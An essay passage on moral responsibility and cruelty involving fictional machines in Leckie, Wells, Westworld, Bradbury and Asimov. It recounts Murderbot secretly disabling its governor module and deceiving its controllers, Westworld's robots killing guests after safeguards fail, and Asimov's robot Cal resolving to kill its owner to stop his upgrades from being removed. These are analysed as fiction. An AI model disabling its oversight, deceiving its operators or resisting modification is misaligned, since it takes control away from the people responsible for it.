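1. Three of Mianaai's bodies are aboard. One of them enters a control room with a code that the ship thinks is invalid but finds itself responding to anyway. She alters the ship's memories, and an ancillary is soon reciting a false account of a massacre in a temple. The ship realises that this has happened to it before.
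2. Mianaai questions Lieutenant Awn, an officer the ship loves, and tells her to prove her loyalty by spying on another lieutenant, Skaaiat. Awn refuses.
3. Mianaai orders the ancillary in the room to shoot Awn. Elsewhere on board, officers notice that One Esk, the platoon of ancillaries that served under Awn, is agitated, and the ship asks them to sedate it.
4. Awn says she should have died in the temple rather than obey Mianaai there. Mianaai repeats the order. The ancillary shoots Awn, then turns the gun on Mianaai and kills the body that gave the order.
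5. A surviving Mianaai cuts the links between the ship and its bodies. One member of One Esk escapes in a shuttle. Mianaai breaches the engine's heat shield, which destroys the ship and everyone on it.

The survivor takes the name Breq and sets out to kill as many of Mianaai's bodies as she can. Near the end of the novel, Skaaiat tells her that Breq served Awn more faithfully than Skaaiat did. Breq rejects this, SuperSummary reports, because she shot Awn. An ancillary from another platoon held the gun while Breq's body was somewhere else, but she counts the shot as hers because one mind was moving both bodies.

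Carey, in *Lis Carey Reviews*, also blames Breq herself for the killing and says she did it "in cold blood". That fairly describes what Awn would have seen, but it doesn't fit a ship that had just asked someone to sedate part of it.

### Murderbot's governor module

Wells's narrator is a security unit, or SecUnit, made of machine parts and cloned human tissue. A company rents it out as a guard. It privately calls itself Murderbot because it remembers killing many clients at a mine. A 2025 television series adapts the first book, *All Systems Red*.

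A SecUnit has a governor module in its head that punishes it for disobedience. *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023) quotes Murderbot comparing the punishment to "being shot by a high-grade energy weapon, only from the inside out." The module can punish a SecUnit for speaking rudely to a client, and it will "fry" one that strays more than a hundred metres from all its clients.

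Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, point out that Wells's fully mechanical robots do not have governor modules. They follow their programming, so there is nothing to punish. Only machines with human tissue have the modules, which suggests that the manufacturer knows these machines can refuse.

Slocombe and Dennis distinguish between conceiving of an act, desiring it and performing it. A module could in principle intervene at any of these stages, but the one in Wells's books mostly leaves thoughts and desires alone. In the second book, *Artificial Condition* (2018), a ComfortUnit, a machine built for sex, wants to kill its owner, Tlacey. Tlacey knows this but keeps the ComfortUnit, presumably because she trusts the module to stop it from acting. The module does not stop the ComfortUnit from hiding the words "Please help me" in malware that it sends to Murderbot.

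Murderbot disabled its own module long before the first book begins and pretends to be under control. In the short story "Compulsory" (2018), a mine's computer orders it to stay where it is while a worker called Sekai is about to burn to death. The nearest rescue robot is too far away to help. Murderbot jumps down the shaft, saves Sekai, and then makes the computer believe the computer itself ordered the rescue. With a working module, Murderbot would have had to either let Sekai die or be punished for saving her.

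The massacre is harder for Murderbot to live with, because the company wiped much of its memory. In *All Systems Red*, Murderbot tells its clients that it lost control of its systems and killed people. It says the company then fitted a new module, which it hacked to prevent another massacre. In *Artificial Condition*, it admits that it may instead have hacked the module in order to kill. It goes back to the mine and discovers that neither account is quite right. A rival mining operation had planted malware to stop the cargo machines and get its own shipment out first. The malware spread through the security system to the SecUnits, which attacked everyone, including each other, and 57 people died.

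Murderbot killed people, but Slocombe and Dennis conclude that it is not culpable because it had no control over what it did. Nobody gave it a cruel order. The saboteurs only wanted to stop some cargo machines, but they were at least reckless in releasing a program they could not contain into a place full of armed guards.

Murderbot's dread makes sense even if it did nothing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that no bystander feels, which Williams called agent-regret, and people would think less of him if he didn't. Agent-regret is easy to mistake for guilt, especially for someone who can't remember what happened.

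### Override, pain and changed wishes

These books contain three ways of making an unwilling machine obey, and they do not excuse it equally.

A commander can override what the machine wants. In *All Systems Red*, a murderous survey company uses a combat override module to turn a SecUnit into what Murderbot calls a "gun puppet". Someone plants a module in Murderbot, which shoots itself before the takeover is complete so that it can't hurt its clients. An override completely excuses a machine for what its body does afterwards, because the machine no longer controls it. We can still judge what the machine did while it had control, and Murderbot did as much as anyone could ask. The malware at the mine also worked as an override, but it came without warning.

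A commander can leave the machine free to refuse but make refusal agonising. How far this excuses the machine depends on how bad the pain is and on what the order demands. If a governor module used pain to force a SecUnit to humiliate a client, few people would blame the SecUnit. If it forced the SecUnit to kill the client, the excuse would be weaker, because the SecUnit would be taking someone's life to spare itself pain. Pain can also be so bad that the victim cannot think at all, and then it works like an override. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) says that threats range from mild to overwhelming, and that any line marking where a person stops having alternatives would be arbitrary.

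A commander can also change what the machine wants, so that it obeys willingly. If she implants a new wish just before giving the order, the machine has much the same excuse as the surgeon drugged into cruelty. It has very little excuse if she only appeals to a loyalty it has had for years and could have questioned.

An override therefore excuses the machine most. A machine that obeys because of pain or changed wishes still decides to act, so the degree to which it is excused depends on how much of the decision was its own.

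*Justice of Toren* is hard to classify. Mianaai altered the ship's memories but evidently did not make it want Awn dead, and no one threatens it with pain. According to SuperSummary, the ship obeyed because it believed it had to in order to conceal that another Mianaai already controlled it. That is a tactical judgment, so the ship is not a gun puppet. But the judgment depended on its memories, and a mind that someone has been editing is less responsible for its mistakes.

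### Whether the ship could have refused

Right after killing Awn, the same ancillary killed Mianaai, which seems to prove that the ship could have refused to shoot Awn. Nobody is known to have reprogrammed it between the two shots, and holding fire is a much smaller act of disobedience than shooting one's ruler. The ship also had a motive to refuse, since One Esk was already agitated before anyone fired.

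One can reply that killing Awn changed the ship by breaking its habit of obedience. It had obeyed Mianaai for more than a thousand years, and up to the last moment it could treat the order as one more to get through. Similarly, a man may work for a brutal employer for years and leave only after helping to do something unforgivable, and it doesn't follow that he could have left the day before.

That explains why the ship rebelled when it did, but it doesn't show that the ship was unable to rebel earlier. Strange Horizons traces Breq's rejection of Mianaai to her love for Awn, but the ship already loved Awn before it shot her. Grief seems to have given it a stronger motive to rebel, but not obviously a new ability to do so.

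Whether the two differ depends on what one holds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Keyne, who hands over his wallet when a mugger threatens his life. Keyne could have refused in the sense that he controlled his arm and knew how to keep it still, but he could not have refused given how much more he values his life than his money. The encyclopedia finds no clear answer about which sense matters for responsibility. Likewise, the ship's machinery would have let it refuse, but perhaps it could not have done so with the beliefs and habits it had at that moment.

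The second shot may also have been an act of obedience. The reform-minded Mianaai had also tampered with the ship's memory, years before, and she might have left instructions to act against her rival. Breq comes to think that acting for one Mianaai or the other was "indistinguishable". If the ship was following the reformer's instructions, the second shot doesn't show whether it was free to withhold the first, and the ship loses most of the credit for rebelling. But Leckie gives Breq so much grief and anger that this is hard to accept as the whole explanation.

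### Frankfurt's argument applied to the ship

All of this assumes that blame depends on whether the ship could have refused. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against that assumption with the case of Jones and Black. He agreed that coercion usually excuses people, but denied that the lack of an alternative is what excuses them.

Before bringing in Black, he has Jones decide, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens Jones with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. Frankfurt describes different versions of Jones:

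- A stubborn Jones always does what he has decided, whatever the cost. The threat has no effect on him, so he is fully responsible.
- A terrified Jones forgets that he had already decided and acts from fear alone. He may be responsible for his earlier decision, but not for the act.
- A reasonable Jones would have given in to the threat, but as it happens he acts on his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as he would have been if nobody had threatened him.

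The reasonable Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt introduced Black to answer the objection that Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Black can use whatever would leave Jones no alternative, even direct manipulation of his brain. In a handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Black has an implant in Jones's brain that will activate at the first sign of Jones deciding otherwise.

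Mianaai's access code may have worked like that implant. Suppose it would have forced the ship to fire as soon as the ship began to refuse, leaving it no alternative. If the code made the ship fire, the ship is like the terrified Jones and has an excuse. If the ship fired to keep a secret, as SuperSummary says, the code played no part, and on Frankfurt's view the ship is as much to blame as if the code had not existed. The dispute over whether the ship could have refused then matters much less than why it fired.

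On Frankfurt's approach, a reason excuses an act only if the agent was moved by it. This also rules out defending the ship's obedience on the grounds that refusing might have led Mianaai to destroy it with everyone on board, as happened when it did rebel. Saving those lives would have been a far better reason to obey than secrecy, but it was not the reason the ship acted on.

Many philosophers still think that someone can be blamed only if they could have acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one argument for this, which starts from the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If the ship could not hold its fire, it had no duty to, and it is then hard to say what it did wrong. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* agrees with Frankfurt that people could be responsible even if determinism were true, but calls his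 argument for this a bad one. It maintains that someone who begins with the commonsense view has no reason to give it up after hearing stories about Black.

One defense of the commonsense view is that an implant that never activates leaves Jones with every ability he had before. On this view, the ship is to blame because it could have refused to fire, or at least begun to refuse. Frankfurt and this kind of critic would therefore both blame the ship if it fired for its own reasons, but they disagree about whether it had an alternative.

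### Superior orders

Soldiers accused of atrocities have often said that they were following orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows this defence only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is mainly for people accused of war crimes.

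Awn, a human soldier, had obeyed Mianaai during the temple massacre. If that was a crime against humanity, Article 33 would not help her, and she seems to judge herself by a similar standard when she says she should have died rather than obey. Article 33 would hardly help the ship either. It was obliged to obey its ruler, but an order to shoot an officer without trial because she won't spy on a colleague is plainly wrong. Radch law might well permit the order, since Mianaai makes the law, but the ship's horror suggests that it knew the order was wrong anyway.

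A SecUnit with a working governor module would have to plead duress instead. In 1996 Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, admitted to an international tribunal that he had helped to shoot prisoners near Srebrenica. When he objected, his superiors had told him that he could join the victims. The tribunal's appeal judges ruled three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce his sentence. Article 31 of the Rome Statute is more lenient. It accepts duress from a threat of death or serious bodily harm, provided the person acts reasonably and does not intend a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid. A SecUnit that killed a client would probably fail that test if it acted to escape pain, but might pass if it would otherwise have died.

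The comparison with a soldier fails in several ways. Article 33 is based on the assumption that a soldier judges an order before obeying it, and it is partly meant to give him a reason to refuse. A machine under an override cannot refuse, so a threat of prosecution cannot change what it does.

Mianaai can also erase knowledge from her ship's memory, which a human commander cannot do to a soldier. Article 33 excuses only soldiers who did not know that an order was unlawful, and a commander who can edit memories could create that ignorance whenever she needed it. Any version of the rule for machines would have to account for who caused the ignorance.

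A soldier also has a standing that an ancillary lacks. He had a life before the army and may have a court or another officer to appeal to. The ship's only superior is Mianaai, in one body or another. *The Politics of Justice* (2016) observes that Mianaai, in revealing Breq's origins in a later book, exposes her as "an it, a thing, a tool". According to SuperSummary, a doctor called Strigan tells Breq in the first novel that she is a piece of equipment and scoffs at the idea that an ancillary could have personal reasons for anything. It would be unfair to treat the ship as equipment when it asks for protection and as a soldier when it disobeys or kills.

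### Why the ship's guilt does not reduce Mianaai's

If the ship deserves some of the blame for Awn's death, that doesn't make Mianaai less to blame. Blame is a judgment on what a particular person did, knew and intended, and those facts about Mianaai are the same whether or not the ship is also to blame. A repair bill is different. If two boys break a window and one pays half the bill, the other owes only half, because the owner needs the money only once.

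One can test this by varying the ship's state of mind while keeping Mianaai's conduct the same. She orders an ancillary to shoot an officer who has refused to spy, whether the ship is a mindless tool, a reluctant servant or an eager killer. It would be strange if she became less guilty because the ship turned out to have a conscience that it ignored.

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who orders a crime is likewise responsible for it if it occurs or is attempted. So is a person who commits a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible.

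A subordinate's choices can leave a commander with less to answer for. If Mianaai had told the ship to arrest Awn and it had shot her instead, Mianaai would be less to blame for the death. That is because she would have ordered something less bad, and it would be true even if the ship had misheard her and deserved no blame. Frankfurt's Black, who is ready to interfere if Jones doesn't do the deed himself, is an extreme case. As long as Jones acts for his own reasons, Black has done nothing to bring the deed about, and we can blame him only for being ready to interfere. Mianaai did help bring about Awn's death, because she twice ordered the ship to shoot her.

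The ship's attachment to Awn, if anything, gives Mianaai more to answer for. If the ship were only a gun, Mianaai would have wronged only Awn. If it is a mind that can love and grieve, she also wronged the ship by using its obedience to make it kill someone it loved. The ship can be wronged in this way and still be guilty. Breq acts as though she believes both, since she hunts Mianaai for years and still says that she herself shot Awn.

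## Westworld and "Punishment Without Crime": cruelty to the machine

Anaander Mianaai wronged her ship only if it could feel something. In other stories, the machines seem to feel nothing, or their feelings are in doubt. In Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973) and Ray Bradbury's "Punishment Without Crime" (1950), companies build robots that look human so that customers can pay to attack them.

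### A villain built to lose

*Westworld* takes place at Delos, a resort where guests pay $1,000 a day to live among robots in imitations of the Old West, medieval Europe and ancient Pompeii. Guests may sleep with the robots, fight them or kill them. Peter Martin is visiting for the first time with his friend John Blane, who has been before. In the Western park, Peter shoots a robot called the Gunslinger in a saloon. Technicians repair it. The next day it returns and threatens John, and Peter shoots it again.

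Delos has in effect given the Gunslinger a cruel order to frighten people, but has programmed it to lose. Guests know that the Gunslinger is a machine, expect to beat it, and have paid for the threat, whereas the two men who ran from Andrew in "The Bicentennial Man" did not know that he was harmless. As long as the safeguards hold, it is hard to see how the Gunslinger's simulated cruelty wrongs the guests.

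The guns will not fire at a living body, which protects guests who mistake one another for robots. The robots are programmed to let guests win their fights, and the supervisors can cut the power if something goes wrong. The first failures are small. A mechanical rattlesnake bites John, and a serving maid in the medieval park refuses a guest's advances. Then a robot knight kills a guest in a sword fight. The supervisors shut off the power, but this traps them in their control room, where they suffocate, while the robots keep running on reserve power. When the Gunslinger next issues a challenge, John thinks it is another game, and the robot shoots him dead.

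John dies partly because the pretence has worked so well. Anywhere else, he would have run from a stranger reaching for a gun, but at Delos he has learned that threats are harmless, and the resort has given him no way to recognise a real one.

Crichton complained that audiences remembered only the robot running amok. He thought the scene in which people discuss whether to shut the resort was as central to the film, and said he had wanted to warn against corporate greed. The staff saw the breakdowns spreading and kept the guests in the parks. They may not have been able to predict what the Gunslinger would do, but like the tiger's owner, they knew enough to be at fault.

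### When the robots can suffer

The television series *Westworld* (2016 to 2022) calls its robots hosts. Each host repeats a daily story, and the staff erase its memory afterwards. The hosts' programming prevents them from harming human guests. In the first episode, two bandits, also hosts, attack the parents of a host called Dolores. Another host, Teddy, shoots the bandits but cannot hurt a guest known as the Man in Black, who kills him and drags Dolores away. The Man in Black is annoyed that she doesn't recognise him after thirty years of visits.

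The hosts start to malfunction after an update that lets traces of old memories back into their behaviour. The staff ask Dolores whether she could hurt any living thing. She answers no, and they send her back to the park, where she swats a fly. Asking her is no better as a safety test than Susan Calvin's first interviews in "Little Lost Robot", where the robot she was looking for lied.

The first season gradually reveals that the hosts can suffer. A guest who shoots one does what Peter did in the film, but now there is a victim. Erasing the victim's memory does not undo the wrong. A surgeon who operated without anaesthetic and then gave the patient a drug to make him forget would still have tortured him. The park's writers are also more guilty than they seemed. They scripted the attack on Dolores's family as entertainment, but if hosts have feelings, they are ordering the bandits to commit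 a real atrocity every day, one the bandits never chose.

The guests' guilt depends on what they could have known. The company tells them the hosts are machines, which partly excuses guests on a first visit but is a poor excuse for the Man in Black, who has watched hosts weep and plead for thirty years. Like Garrett in "Usher II", he has reason to doubt what he has been told, and he would only have to give up a game to stop.

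The Man in Black began as a shy young guest who fell in love with Dolores. In the second season, he shoots and kills his own daughter because he is convinced that she is a host. A gun like those in the film, which do not fire at living bodies, would have saved her. The usual theory is that cruelty to machines spreads to people by making the perpetrator crueller. The Man in Black has become crueller, but the series suggests another way it can spread, since he kills his daughter because he can no longer tell humans from hosts.

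### George Hill's purchase

"Punishment Without Crime" appeared in the magazine *Other Worlds* in March 1950, a month before the first version of "Usher II". According to the review blog SFF Remembrance, George Hill is about fifty, and his wife Katherine, some twenty years younger, is having an affair. George wants to kill her but can't bring himself to do it, so he goes to Marionettes, Inc., a company that makes lifelike telepathic androids, and orders a copy of her to kill instead. The copy talks to him, almost taunting him, and he kills it, with fake blood supplied by the makers.

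The police then arrest George and other customers for murder. His lawyer explains that the government is cracking down on androids, and that ten years earlier or later he would probably have gone free. George loses his grip on reality and waits calmly for the electric chair until he sees the real Katherine outside his cell. He comes to his senses long enough to realise what has happened to him.

George's death sentence is absurd if the copy felt nothing, because the state would be executing a man for destroying an object. The reviewer, however, describes the copy as sentient to some degree. If that is right, George killed something that could be wronged, and the court was at least right to take the killing seriously. The lawyer's remark about timing suggests that the court never considered whether the copy could feel, since nothing about the androids' minds would have changed in ten years.

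Theme Ontology's *Punishment Without Crime*, an entry on a television version, calls the case a travesty of justice because George thought he was doing nothing wrong and a major company openly helped him. This defence is weaker in Bradbury's original. The reviewer says that even buying such a copy is illegal there, so George could have expected some punishment, though hardly death.

Even if the copy was only an object, George wanted to kill his wife, Katherine, and chose the object because it looked like her. Theme Ontology describes his plan as a harmless way to vent his anger. If venting works, the copy may have saved Katherine's life, and anyone who judges cruelty to robots only by its effects on people would have a reason to let Marionettes, Inc. stay in business. But that person should want the company shut down if killing a copy makes it easier to kill the original.

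### Anderson's argument

In her paper on "The Bicentennial Man," Susan Leigh Anderson argues that the Three Laws are wrong whether or not the robot Andrew has moral standing. If he does, the Laws wrongly make him a slave. Even if he doesn't, she argues, rules that let people mistreat him are bad for human beings.

Anderson begins by going through the qualities that philosophers have thought necessary for moral standing, and looks for each of them in the story:

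| Requirement | Who proposed it | Evidence that Andrew meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to suffer | Jeremy Bentham, Peter Singer | He enjoys carving, and quivers when he realises he cannot protect himself |
| Self-consciousness | Immanuel Kant | He asks a robot surgeon to operate "upon me" |
| Being able to want what one has a right to | Michael Tooley | He tells a judge that he wishes for freedom |
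| Being a moral agent | Tibor Machan | He finds creative ways to follow the Laws, as if he could have done otherwise |
| Emotion, among six marks of a person | Mary Anne Warren | Very little, until he whispers "Little Miss" as he dies |

She thinks Andrew satisfies most of these, and doubts that emotion should count for much, since it so often leads people to behave badly. But she concedes that a real robot would find it very hard to prove it met any of them. However well it behaved, a sceptic could answer that somebody had programmed it to.

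So she supposes, for the sake of argument, that Andrew has no moral standing, and turns to what Kant wrote about animals. Kant thought that animals exist only as a means to human ends and that people have only indirect duties regarding them. He condemned mistreating them because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men." He thought kindness to animals also carried over to people, so a master should keep a faithful dog when it is too old to work. The dog's service resembles a human servant's, and rewarding it helps the master do his duty to people.

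Anderson applies this to the two men who torment Andrew on the road. The Laws leave him defenceless against their cruelty, which may lead them to treat other people worse. She thinks this happens in the story, because the men go on to call his rescuer "pudgy". She concludes that any ethical laws must require respect for beings without moral standing if there is "any chance" that mistreating them would affect how people treat one another.

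She sets two limits on this conclusion. First, Kant's reasoning assumes that the mistreated thing looks or behaves like a human being, so the argument is stronger for more lifelike robots. It applies well to Andrew, but hardly to a dishwasher. Second, the argument does not give a robot the status of a human being. Kant allowed people to make animals work for them, and on his view they could do the same with robots, provided they did not mistreat them.

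In the journal version of the paper, Anderson argues that people would have a reason to treat animals and robots respectfully even if Kant were right that they have no standing, a view she does not endorse. She also admits that, strictly speaking, the Three Laws do not permit people to do anything, since they are rules for robots. Without other rules, though, it is natural to take them as permission.

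This admission suggests a simpler remedy than abandoning the Laws. If courts could enforce the World Legislature's ban on orders that harm robots, the ban would address the worry about human character without changing the robots. Anderson could still object that Andrew was a slave, but she would have to return to her claim that he has moral standing.

The word "pudgy" is also weak evidence that cruelty spreads. The men insult George only minutes after they start bullying Andrew, so they were more likely unpleasant already. "Any chance" is a very low standard for a ban. Boxing and crime novels might each make somebody a little crueller, but a legislator would want to know how large the effect was before banning them.

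Critics often complain that Kant misses the obvious reason not to beat a dog, which is that it hurts the dog. The last man on Earth would do wrong by beating one, even though he would never meet another human being. This complaint doesn't apply to a robot that feels nothing, because the robot can't suffer. Kant's argument may therefore suit such robots better than the animals he had in mind.

### What cruelty reveals about a person

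Sparrow, the philosopher who wrote about responsibility for autonomous weapons, argues in *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots* that cruelty to a robot can be a fault even if it never leads to cruelty toward people. He thinks such behaviour may reveal something about a person's character, and that this is reason enough to criticise it. He writes, "Viciousness towards robots is real viciousness." On this view, George Hill's act would be open to criticism even if it had left him calmer, because he wanted to kill his wife and paid to kill a robot copy of her.

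Sparrow sees no reason to praise someone for being kind to a robot, and he admits that this difference from his view of cruelty is puzzling. His explanation draws on the nature of virtue and vice and on the moral significance of self-deception. Perhaps kindness requires seeing what others actually need, and a machine needs nothing. Late in the film *Westworld*, Peter finds a woman chained in a dungeon and gives her water, and she short-circuits because she is a robot. Peter deserves credit for trying to help, but only because he thought she was human.

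Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher of technology, thinks virtue and vice should be judged alike. He points out that cruelty takes understanding too, since someone who harms a robot on purpose has to know where it is vulnerable. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) is, by its own account, the first experiment on the question. Its questionnaire tested whether observers condemn bad treatment of robots more readily than they praise good treatment, and the answers did not confirm Sparrow's asymmetry. Sparrow can reply that he was describing how people ought to judge, not how they do, but he began from his own intuitions, so it matters if other people don't share them.

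A bigger difficulty is that the same act can reveal different things. Sparrow (2023), in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, discusses a young woman on a night out in Brisbane who kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head. He calls her impulse "quintessentially human" and says that when robots are used to spy on people and police them, some hostility may be a sign of a healthy democracy. One would need to know why she kicked it, since she might have enjoyed imagining a dog in pain or might have disliked police equipment.

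The same goes for the guests in *Westworld*. Peter shoots a machine that is playing a villain, in a game whose rules he knows. The Man in Black wants Dolores to remember him, so he wants a victim who knows who is hurting her. That is a much worse sign about him, and would be even if Dolores felt nothing.

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald, in an article named after Dolores, are more concerned with what the behaviour does to the person. They don't think robots have rights, because robots are instruments with crude social abilities and no dignity. But they argue that people respond to robots as if they were persons, before thinking about it, and that this creates lasting feelings and habits that can corrupt people's character. If so, a guest at Delos could not protect his character just by remembering that the Gunslinger was a machine.

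Unlike Sparrow's objection, this one depends on the prediction that people who are brutal to robots will become less gentle with other people. If they don't, it is unclear what has been corrupted.

### Standing that depends on relationships

All these arguments depend on finding out what a robot is, or what kind of person its owner is, before deciding how to treat the robot. Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel want to start from the relationship between person and robot. *Towards a social-relational approach* objects that the usual theories require knowing an entity's real features, and a sceptic can always question whether we do. It proposes going by the features people experience in a particular relationship with a robot and in the wider society around it. Gunkel similarly argues that people meet and respond to another being before they settle what it is.

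The Martins come to accept Andrew in much the same way. Little Miss, the younger daughter, tells her father that she doesn't know what Andrew feels inside, but that she doesn't know what her father feels either. She points out that Andrew reacts to ideas as the two of them do, and asks what more anyone could want.

However, a company can control how its machines appear. It could build a robot that begs not to be switched off, so that customers keep paying, and put a machine that really suffers in a plain metal box. Relationships can also mislead. Teddy loves Dolores, the technicians repair her and the guests use her for sport, and anyone defending a relational theory has to explain which of them sees her properly. Slave owners also had relationships with their slaves, and saw them as property.

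A relational philosopher can answer that a whole society's relationships are open to criticism. But the obvious criticism of slavery rests on facts about the slaves, who suffered and wanted to be free whether or not their owners saw it. Little Miss's remark is a good reason to treat behaviour as evidence of feeling. It doesn't show that the appearance of feeling would be enough if the feeling were missing.

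Coeckelbergh has also argued, more modestly, for giving robots indirect moral standing under certain conditions because of what human beings are like. One of his reasons is that humans are often in doubt about other minds. That reason is more useful to a guest in the television series, who can't tell whether the host in front of him suffers and so has good reason to be careful.

### Whether a robot is like a dog

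Kate Darling, who studies the ethics of robots, has used Kant's argument about animals to suggest that people should treat social robots well. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio replied in 2018 that the comparison is misleading because a dog suffers when someone kicks it and a robot does not. Someone who tortures a dog has to ignore its pain or enjoy it, but someone who smashes a robot only has to ignore that the act resembles hurting a living thing, as an actor does when he stabs another actor with a rubber knife.

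One can answer that people recognise suffering by its outward signs, which a lifelike robot also shows, so a man who learned to ignore a robot's screams might be slower to react to a neighbour's. But he might not, since surgeons learn to cut into people without flinching and remain gentle at home. The argument can't be settled without evidence about how people who mistreat robots treat other people.

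### What people do when asked to hurt a robot

Darling once ran a workshop in which people played with Pleos, small robot dinosaurs, for about an hour. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, she then handed out knives and hatchets and asked them to attack the robots. They refused, even when she offered to let them save their own dinosaur by killing somebody else's. A participant stepped forward only after she threatened to destroy all the robots unless someone destroyed one.

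This was a demonstration with no comparison group, and people may also be reluctant to wreck an expensive toy in front of others. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues tested the reaction more carefully in 2013. They showed about forty people one video of someone treating a Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. Viewers showed more physiological arousal during the torture video, and afterwards reported more negative feelings and some pity for the robot. Playing with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand made no difference. In a later brain-scanning study with fourteen people, the same group found that viewers were more concerned about a mistreated human than a mistreated robot.

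Distress does not always stop people from hurting a robot. In 2005 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. An experimenter told each of twenty participants to give the robot stronger and stronger electric shocks when it made mistakes. Some said they felt sorry for it, but all of them went up to the maximum. When the victim was a person in the same room, 40 per cent of Milgram's participants did. The participants evidently distinguished sharply between a robot and a person, which gives some support to Johnson and Verdicchio.

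Children may not distinguish so sharply. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues (2015) put a robot in a Japanese shopping mall, where some children blocked its way, kicked it and punched it. Nomura's team interviewed twenty-three of these children, aged five to nine. Most had done it out of curiosity or for fun while thinking of the robot as humanlike, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing. By Sparrow's standard, this looks worse than anything Bartneck's adults did, though few people would draw firm conclusions about a five-year-old's character from it.

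There is also some evidence that how people treat a robot reflects what they are already like. In an experiment by Darling and two colleagues (2015), people who had scored high on a test of concern for others hesitated longer before hitting a small robot bug with a mallet. This fits Sparrow's view quite well, but it does not show that hitting the bug would have made anyone less concerned about others.

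### Whether it carries over to people

None of these experiments followed the participants to see whether they later treated people worse. If anything, feeling upset by a video of a tortured dinosaur suggests that a person's sympathy is working normally, and it is not a step towards hurting a human being. Kant's claim is about people who keep hurting something until it no longer bothers them, and an hour in a laboratory is too short to test that.

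The research on animals is older and gives Kant less support than one might expect. In 1999 Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared the criminal records of 153 people who had abused animals with those of 153 neighbours. The abusers were more likely to have committed violent crimes, but also thefts and drug offences. Their violence against people was as likely to come before the animal abuse as after it. This suggests that some people break all sorts of rules, and it gives little support to the idea that they start with animals and move on to humans.

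Violent video games are a closer comparison for Delos, since the players know that nobody is being hurt. A 2018 analysis by Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time, and found a small increase in physical aggression among those who played violent games. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) surveyed about a thousand British teenagers and their carers and found no link. Even the increase in Prescott's analysis falls far short of the Man in Black's violence. But guests at Delos strike bodies that bleed instead of pressing buttons, and Anderson would expect the hosts' likeness to people to matter.

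Researchers could test her premise by randomly assigning people either to abuse a humanlike robot over several weeks or to use it normally, then measuring how they treat other people. An ethics committee might well hesitate to approve this because, if the premise is true, the experiment would make some participants crueller.

The best available evidence on George Hill's plan comes from an experiment with a punching bag. Brad Bushman (2002) had 600 students write essays, then gave each an insulting review, supposedly from another student. Some then hit the bag while looking at a picture of the person they thought had insulted them. Others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes. Afterwards, all of them could blast the reviewer with loud noise. Those who had hit the bag while thinking about the reviewer were the angriest and most aggressive, and those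 who had sat quietly were the least aggressive. The experiment used a punching bag rather than an android and measured noise blasts rather than murder, but Marionettes, Inc. had sold George a much more realistic likeness of the person he was angry with, and it probably made him angrier.

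## "Cal" and present-day AI: machines asked to play or carry out cruelty

Bushman used a punching bag to test how pretend violence affects the person who commits it. Asimov's late story "Cal," about a robot who tries to write murder mysteries, raises a similar question about a machine.

### Cal's imaginary victims

Cal belongs to Mr Northrop, a well-known mystery writer, and decides he wants to write too. Northrop pays a technician to give him a series of upgrades. In the fullest summary, Writing Atlas' *Cal*, the robot's first story is gibberish. The second makes sense but is badly spelled and features a very polite burglar, and the third is a better attempt at a mystery. Northrop then has the technician give Cal a sense of the ridiculous, and Cal writes a comic story so good that Northrop fears being outdone by his own robot. He tells the technician to undo the upgrades and threatens to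 sue when the man objects. They plan the operation for the next day.

Sources differ by a year on when the story was published. Author Wars' *Cal* lists it as a 30-page pamphlet from 1990, which Doubleday sent to thank subscribers to a series of Asimov reissues. io9's *How Isaac Asimov's Non-Deadly Robots Got Lethal* and Asimov Wiki's *Cal (book)* both give 1991. Most readers will know the story from the collection *Gold* (1995).

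Summaries also disagree about why Cal has trouble with crime fiction. According to io9, the Three Laws prevent him from putting even fictional humans in danger. In Writing Atlas's summary, Northrop complains that the Laws make Cal too preoccupied with punishment. Asimov Wiki says only that Northrop thought the Laws would interfere, and that Cal was getting sick of Northrop's excuses. In the last two summaries, the explanation comes from Northrop, who doesn't want his robot writing the same kind of book as he does. The polite burglar suggests a real difficulty, but perhaps Cal just hadn't learned how burglars behave.

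If io9 is right, Cal's First Law covers far more than Andrew's did. A murder victim in a detective novel is not a human being, and a robot that treated the victim as one would also have to intervene to save Desdemona during a performance of *Othello*.

At the end, Cal sits in his niche and thinks about killing Northrop. According to Writing Atlas, he wonders whether he could do it and concludes that the Laws will not stop him. He resolves to kill "if necessary" in io9's account and has decided on murder in the Asimov Wiki's, but none of the three accounts describes a killing.

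So a robot that may have been unable to kill a character becomes willing to kill a man. By then Cal has switched from crime to comedy, and he wants Northrop dead because Northrop is about to take away his ability to write. This motive resembles HAL's fear of disconnection, and the plot doesn't support the idea that writing about murder gave Cal a taste for it. If any of the upgrades made him dangerous, it was more likely the sense of humour. According to Asimov Wiki, Cal based the comic story on the idea that people are rather stupid, and Calvin blamed a similar contempt for Nestor 10's behaviour.

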